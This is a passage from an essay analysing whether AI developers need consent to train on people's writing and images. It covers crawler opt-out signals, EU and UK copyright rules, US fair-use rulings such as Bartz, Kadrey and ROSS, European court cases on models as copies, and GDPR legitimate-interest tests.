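The best reply to Parfit's argument is that it applies only when the combined effect is bad. A thousand imperceptible increases in pain add up to severe pain, whereas a great many imperceptible contributions to a model's English produce a model that can write English. If learning a common pattern wrongs nobody, the developer can learn such patterns from a billion people without wronging any of them.

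This reply is strong for common patterns. It also changes the developer's argument, because the size of Ana's contribution no longer matters. Learning word order from her posts would be just as harmless if she had written half of the training data.

The reply is weaker where the total includes a real loss. Imagine that 10,000 illustrators lose commissions to an image generator trained on their pictures. Removing any one illustrator's work would have changed nothing, but removing all their work might have left the generator unable to compete. However, a human artist who studied the same pictures in galleries could take the same commissions without wronging anyone, so the illustrators also need to show that the developer gained its ability unfairly, perhaps by copying without permission or payment. If they can, the developer cannot defeat their complaint by pointing out that each illustrator's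 contribution was tiny.

### Refusing without any effect

A person who reads a stranger's diary, puts it back and never mentions it may cause no harm. Most people would still think the diarist was wronged, because it was up to the diarist who could read it. A defender of individual consent can make the same argument about training. Asking Ana respects her as someone who decides about her own affairs, whatever difference her answer makes. O'Neill (2003) gives a related reason for asking in *Some limits of informed consent*, which is that consent procedures assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them.

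Salvaggio objects to telling people that AI uses so much data that nobody's data matters, because this implies that what is personal to them is meaningless. Many of the people Salvaggio has talked to oppose the mechanisation of creative work and don't want to help train systems that advance it. Their reason still holds if one refusal has no effect, just as a vegetarian may refuse meat without expecting to save a particular animal.

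However, respect for the person has limits as a basis for consent. O'Neill distinguishes genetic data about identifiable people from impersonal genetic knowledge, such as what a certain gene does. By the same reasoning, Ana has a say over her posts and anything the model keeps of them, but not over the fact that English adjectives usually come before nouns. The diary comparison is also imperfect, because she published her posts for strangers to read.

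Her case is strongest when she has already said no. A developer that uses her posts anyway overrides her decision about her own writing, even if the model comes out the same. The developer also cannot claim that it needed them. Finding and asking everyone who wrote the 2 billion documents would be enormously expensive, but leaving out her 500 posts would cost the developer almost nothing, because they add almost nothing to the model.

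## Treating silence as permission: opt-out systems

A developer would lose almost nothing by leaving out Ana's 500 posts, but first it has to find out that she objects. Under an opt-out system, she has to tell the developer, which otherwise treats her silence as consent. Opting out is the only choice most people get about AI training, and on the web it usually depends on a signal that a crawler can read.

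### Signals for crawlers

The oldest signal is robots.txt, a text file that a site's owner places at a standard address on the site. It lists crawlers by name, with the pages each one should avoid. Two lines can tell OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, to avoid the whole site. The file dates from the 1990s, when it mostly guided search engines. It works only if a crawler's operator chooses to obey it. A workshop report published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, says that operators of AI crawlers differ considerably in how they treat the file. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, says that AI developers have a history of ignoring it.

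Another limit of robots.txt is that it covers which crawlers may visit a page but not what they may do with it afterwards. Two newer schemes try to cover both. Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of about 20% of the web, published an extension in September 2025 with separate entries for search, AI training, and feeding a page to a model that is answering a question. Under Really Simple Licensing (RSL), robots.txt points to a licence file, which can also set a price. Version 1.0 came out in December 2025, according to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the European think tank Open Future. Reddit, Yahoo and the MIT Press support RSL, but as Search Engine Land points out, its success depends on whether the big AI companies adopt it.

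Other signals are placed in a page's technical headers or inside a file, such as a note in a photo's metadata. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, objects that anyone can alter metadata and that software routinely removes it. The article appeared on the blog of a technology lobby, which has an interest in fewer obligations, but filtering can similarly strip authors' names from web text.

The IETF is trying to agree on a single vocabulary for such signals. The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for its two main drafts, but the group missed it. The latest draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), is dated 19 August and opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect consensus. It defines only two uses that a site can allow or disallow, AI model training and search. According to IETF notes of a March 2026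 meeting, the group had already removed disputed terms about AI output.

The two definitions leave gaps. "Training" covers only models that generate content, so it doesn't seem to cover software that learns to rank job applicants. "Search" excludes summaries, so neither definition covers a chatbot that fetches one of Ana's posts and summarises it.

In the draft, a site that gives no signal has an "unknown" preference, and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then assume. If an owner types the label for training with a capital letter, the software cannot process the line, and the refusal also becomes "unknown". Even when a refusal is written correctly, the draft leaves the developer free to decide whether to follow it.

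### The European rule

EU law settles what silence means. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved it "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for material online. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that a developer who meets a valid reservation needs the rightholder's authorisation. (Whether training a model counts as mining is a separate copyright question, which Szpunar (2026) discusses in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*.)

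The EU's AI Act also requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that signed a voluntary code of practice have promised that their crawlers will obey robots.txt.

Neither law lists the signals that count. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer, tested this by suing LAION, the German non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, sets out the facts. The dataset contains 5.85 billion image links, each paired with a description of the image. LAION downloaded the images in 2021 to check that the descriptions were accurate. One was a preview of a Kneschke photograph on a picture agency's website. The agency's terms, written in ordinary prose, banned access by "automated programs, applets,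 bots or the like".

Hamburg's regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under a separate exception for scientific research. It added that the agency's wording might well have counted as machine-readable, since language models can understand prose. In December 2025 the appeal court also ruled for LAION but rejected that remark. It held that software must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to skip the material automatically, which the software of 2021 could not do. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.* explains that the agency's terms also never mentioned text and data mining, so a machine would have had to infer that the ban covered it.

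Open Future compares two earlier rulings on such reservations by other courts, neither of which concerned AI training. In late 2024, the Amsterdam District Court held in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* that the directive requires no particular technical standard, but that automated systems must in practice be able to detect and process the reservation. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a scraping ban that a company had written into a policy on its public website.

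The Amsterdam and Hamburg appeal judges asked whether a machine could act on the reservation, while the Danish court came close to asking only whether a machine could open the page. The Danish reading makes "machine-readable" mean little more than "online", so the stricter reading seems better. The two Hamburg courts disagreed mainly about which date's technology mattered. The lower court had today's language models in mind, while the appeal court asked what software could do when LAION copied the picture.

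The appeal court's test therefore changes as AI improves. Open Future doubts that a court would reach the same result for copying done in 2025. A sentence in a website's terms that had no legal effect in 2021 may bind developers now, with its wording unchanged.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026. AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

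The Hamburg appeal court held that rightholders cannot opt out of mining for scientific purposes, as heise online's *AI Training* reports, so the wording of a reservation makes no difference to research. The court treated LAION as a research organisation even though companies use its dataset. A non-profit like LAION can therefore list Kneschke's photograph over his objection. A company that copies the picture from the link for commercial training must still respect a valid reservation, but in practice this depends on the company checking for one.

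The European Commission is trying to draw up a list of opt-out signals that developers must recognise. At a workshop in June 2026, participants from all sides disagreed, and the Commission postponed the next one. De Champris reports that the Commission has looked at seven methods and considers none fit for purpose. Creators' advocates are also dissatisfied. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission from the organisation behind the Creative Commons licences, complains that there is "no agreed standard" and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. It calls for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs.

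### How quickly websites closed

Website owners have restricted crawling without waiting for a standard. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply AI training datasets and traced how their restrictions had changed. One of these datasets was C4, a large body of web text that Google researchers drew from Common Crawl. Between 2023 and 2024, new restrictions fully closed about 5% of all the text in C4 and over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Counting websites' terms of service as well, 45% of C4 carried some restriction on crawling.

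How much of C4 developers can use depends on the Hamburg question. If they need only obey signals like robots.txt, 5% is off limits, but if opt-outs written in ordinary prose count, 45% may be.

The audit measured what owners asked for, and many crawlers may have taken the text anyway. It also found that sites' terms of service often forbade what their robots.txt allowed. A developer who wants to comply may not know which to follow. The IETF draft would resolve such conflicts in favour of the refusal, but only where the developer's software recognises both signals.

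### The British consultation

The UK government proposed a similar rule in December 2024. It would have let developers train on copyright works they could lawfully access unless the rightholder had reserved their rights, and would have required developers to disclose more about their sources. The government had received more than 11,500 responses by the end of February 2025. In December 2025, it reported that 88% of those who answered through the online form wanted developers to need a licence in every case, while only 3% backed the government's proposal. In a March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

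These figures are strong evidence that very few organised rightholders, the group best placed to use an opt-out, wanted one. They don't measure British opinion, because the creative industries campaigned hard and most people with no stake in copyright didn't respond. This is a small example of the problem with counting only those who speak up.

### Why Ana's refusal may not arrive

Article 4 gives the right of reservation to the rightholder, which for Ana's posts is normally Ana, but only the forum's owner can edit its robots.txt. Keller and Thomson acknowledge in their draft that a preference in robots.txt shows only what the server's operator wants. The owner might leave the forum open although Ana objects, or close it although she would like her posts to be used. With RSL, the owner can also charge for their use. Kneschke was in the same position, since the agency had made the reservation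 that failed in Hamburg and chosen its wording.

Ana could instead add a line to every post reserving her rights over text and data mining. Under the appeal court's reasoning, this would not have worked in 2021, but it may work today.

Her refusal also doesn't carry over to copies of her posts on other sites. A crawler that visits a copy finds only the signals of the site hosting it. The Commission is studying a registry that would identify works by digital fingerprint. That would help Kneschke, because it could recognise a photograph wherever it appeared. It seems less promising for a three-sentence forum post that somebody has quoted in part, and Ana would have to register each post and perhaps prove that she wrote it.

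Opting out also only stops future collection. The text in C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, years before the owners in Longpre's audit closed their sites to AI. Anyone who already has the dataset can go on training with it, and a new opt-out signal doesn't change a finished model.

She may never learn whether any of this worked. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but the Commission's template asks them to name only the top 10% of the domains they scraped. A small forum could easily be left off the list. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightholders' questions about particular domains, but does not require it.

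### Who stays silent

Opting out takes knowledge, time and usually control of a website. News publishers have lawyers and engineers, while the owner of an old village forum may not have logged in for years. Opt-outs therefore change the mix of sources in the remaining text by more than the total removed would suggest.

Suppose professional news and reference sites supply 20 of every 100 pages in a crawl. Half of them refuse, and so do 2% of all other sites. The developer loses fewer than 12 of every 100 pages, but the professional sites' share of the remaining pages falls from 20% to about 11%. Longpre and colleagues warn that such restrictions, if developers respect them, make training data less diverse and less current.

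When objectors opt out, people who didn't know they could object have more influence on the model than before. This would be a sampling error in an opinion poll, but it is worse for consent because the developer treats silence as an answer, though many of those people never saw the question. The forum member who died in 2012 will stay silent unless the heirs think to object.

### The case for asking people to object

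The best argument for opt-out is the time it would take to ask every author for permission. If finding and asking each author took one minute, clearing 2 billion documents would take about 3,800 years. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) argues that opt-out spares developers from licensing every item while letting rightholders keep control of their work. Biga admits that no rule gives both developers and rightholders the most they could get, and that an opt-out works only with standard machine-readable signals. The EU's system doesn't meet that condition yet.

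The argument about cost deserves weight despite its funding, because a licence-first rule would hurt some developers more than others. Meta could afford to pay large publishers, but a university, or a start-up building a model for a small language, often could not. An opt-in rule would also count many forum members as refusing when they would not mind their posts being used but would never get round to saying so.

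Which mistake is worse depends on what is at stake. Wrongly including a forum post whose author would have objected does limited harm if the post only slightly improves a model's grammar, although it still overrides the author's wishes. Wrongly including a private phone number, or a recording that someone could use to copy a voice, is more serious, so the burden of asking first is easier to justify.

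Opt-out gives organised rightholders a real choice. A newspaper can opt out its whole archive with one file, back that up by blocking crawlers, and then sell access. Cloudflare now blocks AI crawlers unless a site's owner decides otherwise, so for those sites silence counts as refusal, whatever Article 4 provides. The block can also stop university researchers whose mining a reservation could not legally prevent. Open Future sees a risk that, without shared and openly governed standards, opt-outs will give rise to a new layer of intermediaries charging for access to the open web. Ana's forum might earn something under such a system, but the payment would go to its owner.

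## Copyright: permission to copy a work

The reservation that Kneschke relied on without success in Hamburg would have mattered only because copying the photograph without permission can infringe copyright. If an exception allows the copying, the owner's objection has no legal effect. How much say copyright gives contributors over training therefore depends on what copying it forbids and how broad its exceptions are. Courts in Europe and the United States have begun to rule on these questions.

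### One post about a flood

Suppose one of Ana's posts about the flood in her village begins: "The river was in my kitchen by six. The cat took the stairs, I took the cat, and the council took until Tuesday." Copyright protects that wording, but not the facts that the water arrived by six and the council came on Tuesday, the opinion that the council was slow, or Ana's habit of ending on a dry joke. Anyone may report the same flood or joke in the same style.

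Copyright does not protect almost any of what a model gains from the post, such as practice in English word order. But a developer has to copy the whole post to train on it, including the joke about the cat, and that copying falls under Ana's exclusive right. A neighbour can learn the same things without permission because reading the post doesn't involve copying it.

Ana's right therefore covers a technical step in training, but she doesn't own most of what the developer wants from that step. Developers conclude that letting owners forbid the copying would indirectly give them control over facts and style. Rightholders reply that developers copy whole texts because good writing is valuable to them, and that a list of facts would not teach a model to write. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report leaned towards the rightholders on this point, observing that models learn how authors select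 and arrange words, which is close to what copyright protects. But a model can learn how people in general arrange words without keeping any one person's arrangement.

### Four factors, and no question about consent

American courts settle this conflict through fair use. The Copyright Act tells them to weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the defendant. A "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or character, counts in the defendant's favour.
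2. The nature of the work. Novels get more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, compared with the whole.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including markets the owner might reasonably enter.

The owner's objection is not one of the fair use factors. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew asked permission to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The publisher refused, and the group released the parody anyway. The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not weigh against fair use. If training is fair use, a developer may ignore Ana's objection even if she sent it in writing.

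### Two rulings in San Francisco

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on training with books.

Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training was fair use and highly transformative, because the model learned from the books to produce something different, much as a reader learns to write. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since Anthropic replaced each paper copy with one digital copy. Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the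 claims over those books.

Under this ruling, a developer has to obtain a book lawfully but does not need its author's permission. Anthropic bought many of its books second-hand, so their authors received nothing from those sales. Ana's posts are free to read, so a developer can lawfully access them without paying.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the Llama models, which Meta had also trained on pirated books. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative but did not treat the downloads as a separate wrong, because Meta had made them for training. Meta won, though Chhabria stressed that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances.

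The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of them. The later extraction studies likewise found almost nothing of Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama. The authors also argued that Meta's copying cost them the fees they could have charged for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular. An owner could always have charged for the use in dispute, so if that loss counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case.

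Alsup also rejected the argument, but Judge Stephanos Bibas had accepted it four months earlier in a ruling against ROSS Intelligence, a legal research start-up. Bibas held that an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

The American cases disagree about whether a lost training fee counts as harm, and this may be their most important disagreement for a theory of consent. If it does count, owners can give their refusals legal weight by offering licences. Otherwise, they have to show that the model takes buyers away from the work itself. Chhabria's reasoning is logically sound, but it is weaker where companies already buy and sell such licences, because a fee that others already pay is not merely hypothetical.

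### Harm from books that copy nothing

Chhabria suggested an argument, known as market dilution, that the thirteen authors had barely made. A model trained on novels can help people produce enormous numbers of new ones, which together may take readers away from human authors even if none copies a sentence from an existing book.

Suppose readers buy 100,000 new romance novels a month, spread evenly over 100 titles, so each sells 1,000 copies. People then use a model to write 300 more titles that readers like just as much. If total sales stay the same, each title sells 250 copies, and the human authors lose three-quarters of their income from new books.

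Real readers aren't spread evenly across books, and Chhabria expected dilution to vary by type of work. It might barely affect sales of Agatha Christie's books, but it could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. It would affect ordinary romance and spy novels more. The authors lost because they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution, while Meta offered evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales.

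Alsup had dismissed the same worry two days earlier, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce more competing books. Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless books in very little time. His reply is convincing about the difference in scale. The Copyright Office had also accepted dilution as a form of market harm, while admitting that this was uncharted territory.

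Causation is hard to show under this theory, however. If Meta had left out one romance writer's books, or the books of all thirteen authors in the case, Llama would still have learned to write romance. Each author contributes as little to the flood as Ana does to a model's English.

Fair use law partly answers this. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court said that courts should also ask how the market would be affected if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. A judge can therefore consider the effect of developers copying everybody's books, even if one author's book made no difference. Parfit reasons similarly about the thousand torturers.

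A developer could still train a model on old books and on new ones whose publishers had agreed. If the model wrote passable romance, the same flood would reach the bookshops, and the authors who had refused would have no copyright claim because nobody had copied their work. They would be in the same position as Ben, whom the police could identify because other people had shared pictures of the same tattoo.

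### The Westlaw headnotes

ROSS appealed, and on 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld Bibas's ruling. This was the first decision by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use.

The dispute was about Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion, each linked to the passage it summarises. ROSS wanted to build a search engine that would answer a lawyer's question with passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which are free for anyone to use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, the court's opinion, describes how it trained the system:

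1. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions.
2. The memo writers based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, because these were an easy way to frame a question.
3. They graded each passage as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
4. ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable format, and the system learned from them which passages answer which questions.

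Although ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, the courts found that 2,243 of the questions were copies, because they closely followed the headnotes and differed from the wording of the underlying opinions.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the appeals court applied the fair use factors. ROSS argued that using headnotes inside a training process differed from showing them to lawyers. The court replied that both companies used them for the same ultimate purpose, to help people find relevant law, and called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have drawn its questions from the free opinions but used the headnotes because they were quicker. The court wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying". On the fourth factor, ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two services, and some law firms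 had switched.

On the third factor, ROSS pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,000. This did not help, because the court regarded each headnote as a complete work. By the same reasoning, each of Ana's posts would be a complete work. Copyright compares what a developer took with what the contributor made, so this is one of the few places in the subject where it does not matter that her 500 posts are a tiny fraction of a training set.

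The three rulings applied the factors as follows. "For" means that the factor favoured fair use.

| Factor | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (training only) | *Kadrey v. Meta* | *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For | For | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Slightly for |
| Amount used | For | For | Against |
| Market effect | For | For, on the evidence offered | Against |

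The second factor went the developer's way only in the case the developer lost, which suggests how little weight it carries.

As the court pointed out, ROSS's system returned passages that judges had already written rather than generating new text. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) lists two further differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly.

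The reasoning could still apply to generative models. If a court considers the purpose of the finished product rather than the purpose of training, a chatbot that answers questions about today's news has much the same purpose as a newspaper, but one that helps people write emails has a different purpose from a novel in its training data or Ana's account of the flood. This approach would greatly help some contributors but would not help most.

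Groups that speak for authors disagree about the ruling. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightholders, published Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, whose title gives its view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court did a disservice to fair use and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The complaint is serious because a headnote has to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. The court, however, found that the editors' work showed a creative spark. A lower threshold for creativity lets owners control more plain statements of fact.

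In November 2026 ROSS asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The panel's ruling does not bind courts in New York, where the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month. Lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning in the pending AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

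### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

European law gives developers a specific exception for text and data mining instead of a general defence. The 2019 copyright directive defines this mining as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The definition closely describes population regularities, although lawmakers wrote it before chatbots became popular. Since then, people have disputed whether it covers the training of generative models.

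The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is against Google. Someone asked its chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise an article about the Hungarian singer Kozsó's plan to release dolphins into Lake Balaton, according to the law firm REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. The chatbot gave a detailed answer. The article's publisher, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest over both the answer and the training of the model, and the Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice.

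Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered an opinion on 3 November 2026. The Court of Justice of the EU summarises it in a press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still addressed them for completeness, concluding that the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works without permission.

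Under international copyright treaties and EU law, an exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of works and must not unreasonably prejudice the owners' interests. Szpunar thought this exception met all three conditions, but warned that some of the opinion's views on these hypothetical questions were provisional.

Szpunar thought that when a chatbot fetches an article to write a reply, the publisher's rights depend partly on whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by getting round a paywall. They also depend on whether the reply reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. A reply that only reports the facts is lawful. The provider is responsible for infringing replies if they are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures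 against them.

Like Company relied on a special right that EU law gives press publishers, so the opinion would apply to a forum post only by analogy. On the same reasoning, a chatbot could tell its users facts from the post, such as that the flood reached a kitchen by six and that the council came on Tuesday, but it could not repeat the post's line about the cat whenever anyone asked.

Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, which has yet to rule. If the judges agree with him, European copyright owners will be able to refuse to let their works be used for training by validly reserving their rights, without proving harm. American owners cannot refuse this way, but they may win in court if they prove harm, even if they never reserved their rights.

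### Whether a publisher can afford to refuse

Szpunar argued that this balance "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. The competition scholar Thibault Schrepel disagrees. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) examined the opinion's 239 numbered points and found 34 that made some claim about the market. Eighteen of the 34 cited no source, and none cited a competition authority, although five authorities had examined dealings between Google and publishers since 2020. Schrepel says none of the five has found publishers able to bargain.

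Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to crawlers have implicitly agreed to the use of those articles. Szpunar rejected this argument in his opinion, noting that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may suffer in search results. A publisher that cannot block the bots without losing readers has not agreed to anything by letting them in. Schrepel's objection depends on the same fact, since such a publisher also cannot credibly threaten to withhold its articles.

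Schrepel also argues that if a deal fails, the publisher risks losing most of its readers, while the chatbot can base its answers on another publisher's articles. This is premise 3 applied to a company. Others were free to report the facts about the dolphins, so Like Company's refusal would have kept those facts out of Gemini only if nobody else had covered the story.

The objection is strongest when the AI company is Google, because a publisher can block OpenAI's crawler without affecting its place in Google's search results. It is also weaker for a newspaper whose reporting nobody can replace, because that newspaper has something to sell. But for a small publisher facing Google, Schrepel seems right. A right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that cannot afford to use it, and stronger copyright would not change that. Competition authorities could change it, and the European Commission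 was already investigating the same conduct when Szpunar delivered the opinion.

### Is there a copy inside the model?

The copying done in training stops when training ends, but developers distribute and sell the model for years afterward. If the model itself is a copy of a work, the copyright owner has a claim that lasts as long as the model does. Within eight days in November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions on whether a model is such a copy.

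Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. It had to drop its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. Getty then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported by making it available in the UK. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, such as software, but ruled that this model wasn't one because its parameters had never contained or stored Getty's photographs and were instead the product of patterns learned from them. Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point.

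GEMA, which licenses music in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT would print in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and reflect only what they learned from their training data as a whole. The Munich court held that the model must contain the lyrics in some form, since they came out recognisably, and that it did not matter that this form was a set of probabilities. The court also held that the mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copies made to analyse works, and making a model that can reproduce the lyrics goes beyond analysis. It was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

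The judges applied different statutes, but the facts explain much of the difference between their rulings. The Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce particular songs. Getty's remaining claim did not depend on the model reproducing any particular photograph, so the London judge had to decide, in effect, whether learning from a picture is enough to make a model a copy of it. A court could consistently find that a model contains copies of the lyrics but not of the photographs, and research on memorisation supports that distinction.

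Under the Munich approach, developers need consent in advance for whatever the model memorises, because no exception applies. This ties permission to cases where one person's work makes a measurable difference. In practice, nobody can predict which texts a model will memorise, so the songwriter usually discovers the copy only after the developer has released the model. Popular songs are also much more likely than Ana's posts to be memorised and so need consent.

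A second weakness, shown by the London case, is that a developer can copy works in a country whose law allows it and then offer the finished model everywhere. The AI Act's duty to respect European reservations is meant to close this gap, but regulators have to enforce it, and Britain had no equivalent for Getty to use.

### Whose permission copyright requires

Copyright also gives the power to refuse to a work's owner, who is often not its writer. Westlaw's editors wrote the headnotes, but Thomson Reuters owns them. The company objected to ROSS training on them and, as Montgomery-Reeves notes, used them to train its own AI search tool. The case did not depend on whether the editors approved of either use. Many journalists and staff photographers also produce work that their employers own.

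Owners also need the means to enforce their rights. American law generally requires the owner of an American work to register it before suing, and an owner who registers only after the infringement starts usually cannot claim the fixed damages that make a small case worth bringing. Large publishers register routinely. The Copyright Office lets the author of short online texts register up to 50 at once if they appeared within three months of one another, so Ana would need at least ten applications for 500 posts, and many more if the posts span several years. Without fixed damages, she would have to prove how much she lost when a forum post was copied, which is probably nothing.

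Copyright therefore works best as a consent rule for companies and successful authors who own many works, register them and can show that a model reproduces or competes with them. Publishers in this position can often obtain payment, and in Europe they can refuse outright if they can bear the consequences. Copyright works much less well for an occasional writer. In the United States, a developer may lawfully copy the writer's posts if courts follow *Bartz*, and in Europe it may do so unless a valid reservation covers them.

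Copyright gives people no control over what others write about them. If a neighbour posts that Ana's kitchen flooded and that she had no insurance, the neighbour owns the copyright in those sentences. The neighbour can license them to an AI developer, and copyright law gives Ana no say.

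## Data protection: personal data without consent

Data protection law does give Ana a say over her neighbour's post. The claim that she had no insurance is her personal data, no matter who wrote it or owns the copyright. If a developer collects the post, the GDPR lets her ask the developer to show her the data, correct it or erase it, and lets her object to its use. The developer usually doesn't need her consent first, although many people believe it does.

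An organisation needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the need to protect somebody's life, a public task, or legitimate interests. In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explained how these grounds apply to AI models. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), none of the six takes priority over the others.

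Companies that train on web data rely mainly on legitimate interests and seldom on consent. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) explains why. A company that scrapes the web has no relationship with the people whose data it takes, and most likely cannot identify them all to ask for their consent. The EDPB adds that people who put their data online have not agreed to scraping by doing so, even if the site has no robots.txt file.

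This partly corrects premise 1. Under European data protection law, the developer decides first, by weighing its interests against other people's, and individuals have a right to object later. Proving that consent to training is never valid therefore wouldn't prove that the training is unlawful. Premise 3 still holds, because one person's objection changes a model as little as one person's refusal.

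### Ana's posts in three steps

A developer that relies on legitimate interests has to pass three tests.

The developer must first name an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB's examples for AI include a chatbot that assists users and a system that detects fraud. For a general-purpose model whose uses are not yet settled, the draft guidelines recommend stating the broader objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific. Almost any developer can do that. A purpose this vague may be enough to establish the developer's own interest, even though it would be too unspecific for Ana's consent.

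The developer must then show that it needs the personal data and has no equally effective, less intrusive way to reach its goal. Premise 3 complicates this test. If the model would be the same without Ana's posts, the developer did not need them, and the same is true of nearly everyone else's posts. Applying the test person by person would therefore rule out the whole dataset. The EDPB instead looks at how the developer collects data. It asks whether narrower criteria, synthetic data or pseudonymised data (with names replaced by codes) would be enough, and accepts that a developer may need very large volumes of data.

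Finally, the developer must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect. The EDPB compares two hypothetical platforms, one that is open to everyone and warns its users about scraping, and another that blocks crawlers and tells users it does not allow AI training on their data. Only users of the first can expect training. In 2009, Ana's forum neither warned users about scraping nor blocked crawlers. Her post was public, which counts against her, but she could not have expected anyone to build a chatbot from it.

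The draft also describes a text model that would generally pass. Its developer uses only freely accessible pages on which people have manifestly published the content themselves, leaves out works whose owners have reserved their copyright, limits memorisation, names its sources and helps people exercise their rights. Ana's own posts could fit this description, but her neighbour's post about Ana's insurance does not, because Ana didn't publish it. Forums and news sites are full of what people say about one another, so a developer that scrapes the open web would struggle to match the example.

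If one of Ana's posts mentions an illness, a stricter rule applies. The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a special exception covers it. The EDPB offers a partial answer based on a 2019 court ruling on search engines. A developer may not be liable for every item it misses if it filters such data out, deletes what it later finds and stops the model from revealing the rest.

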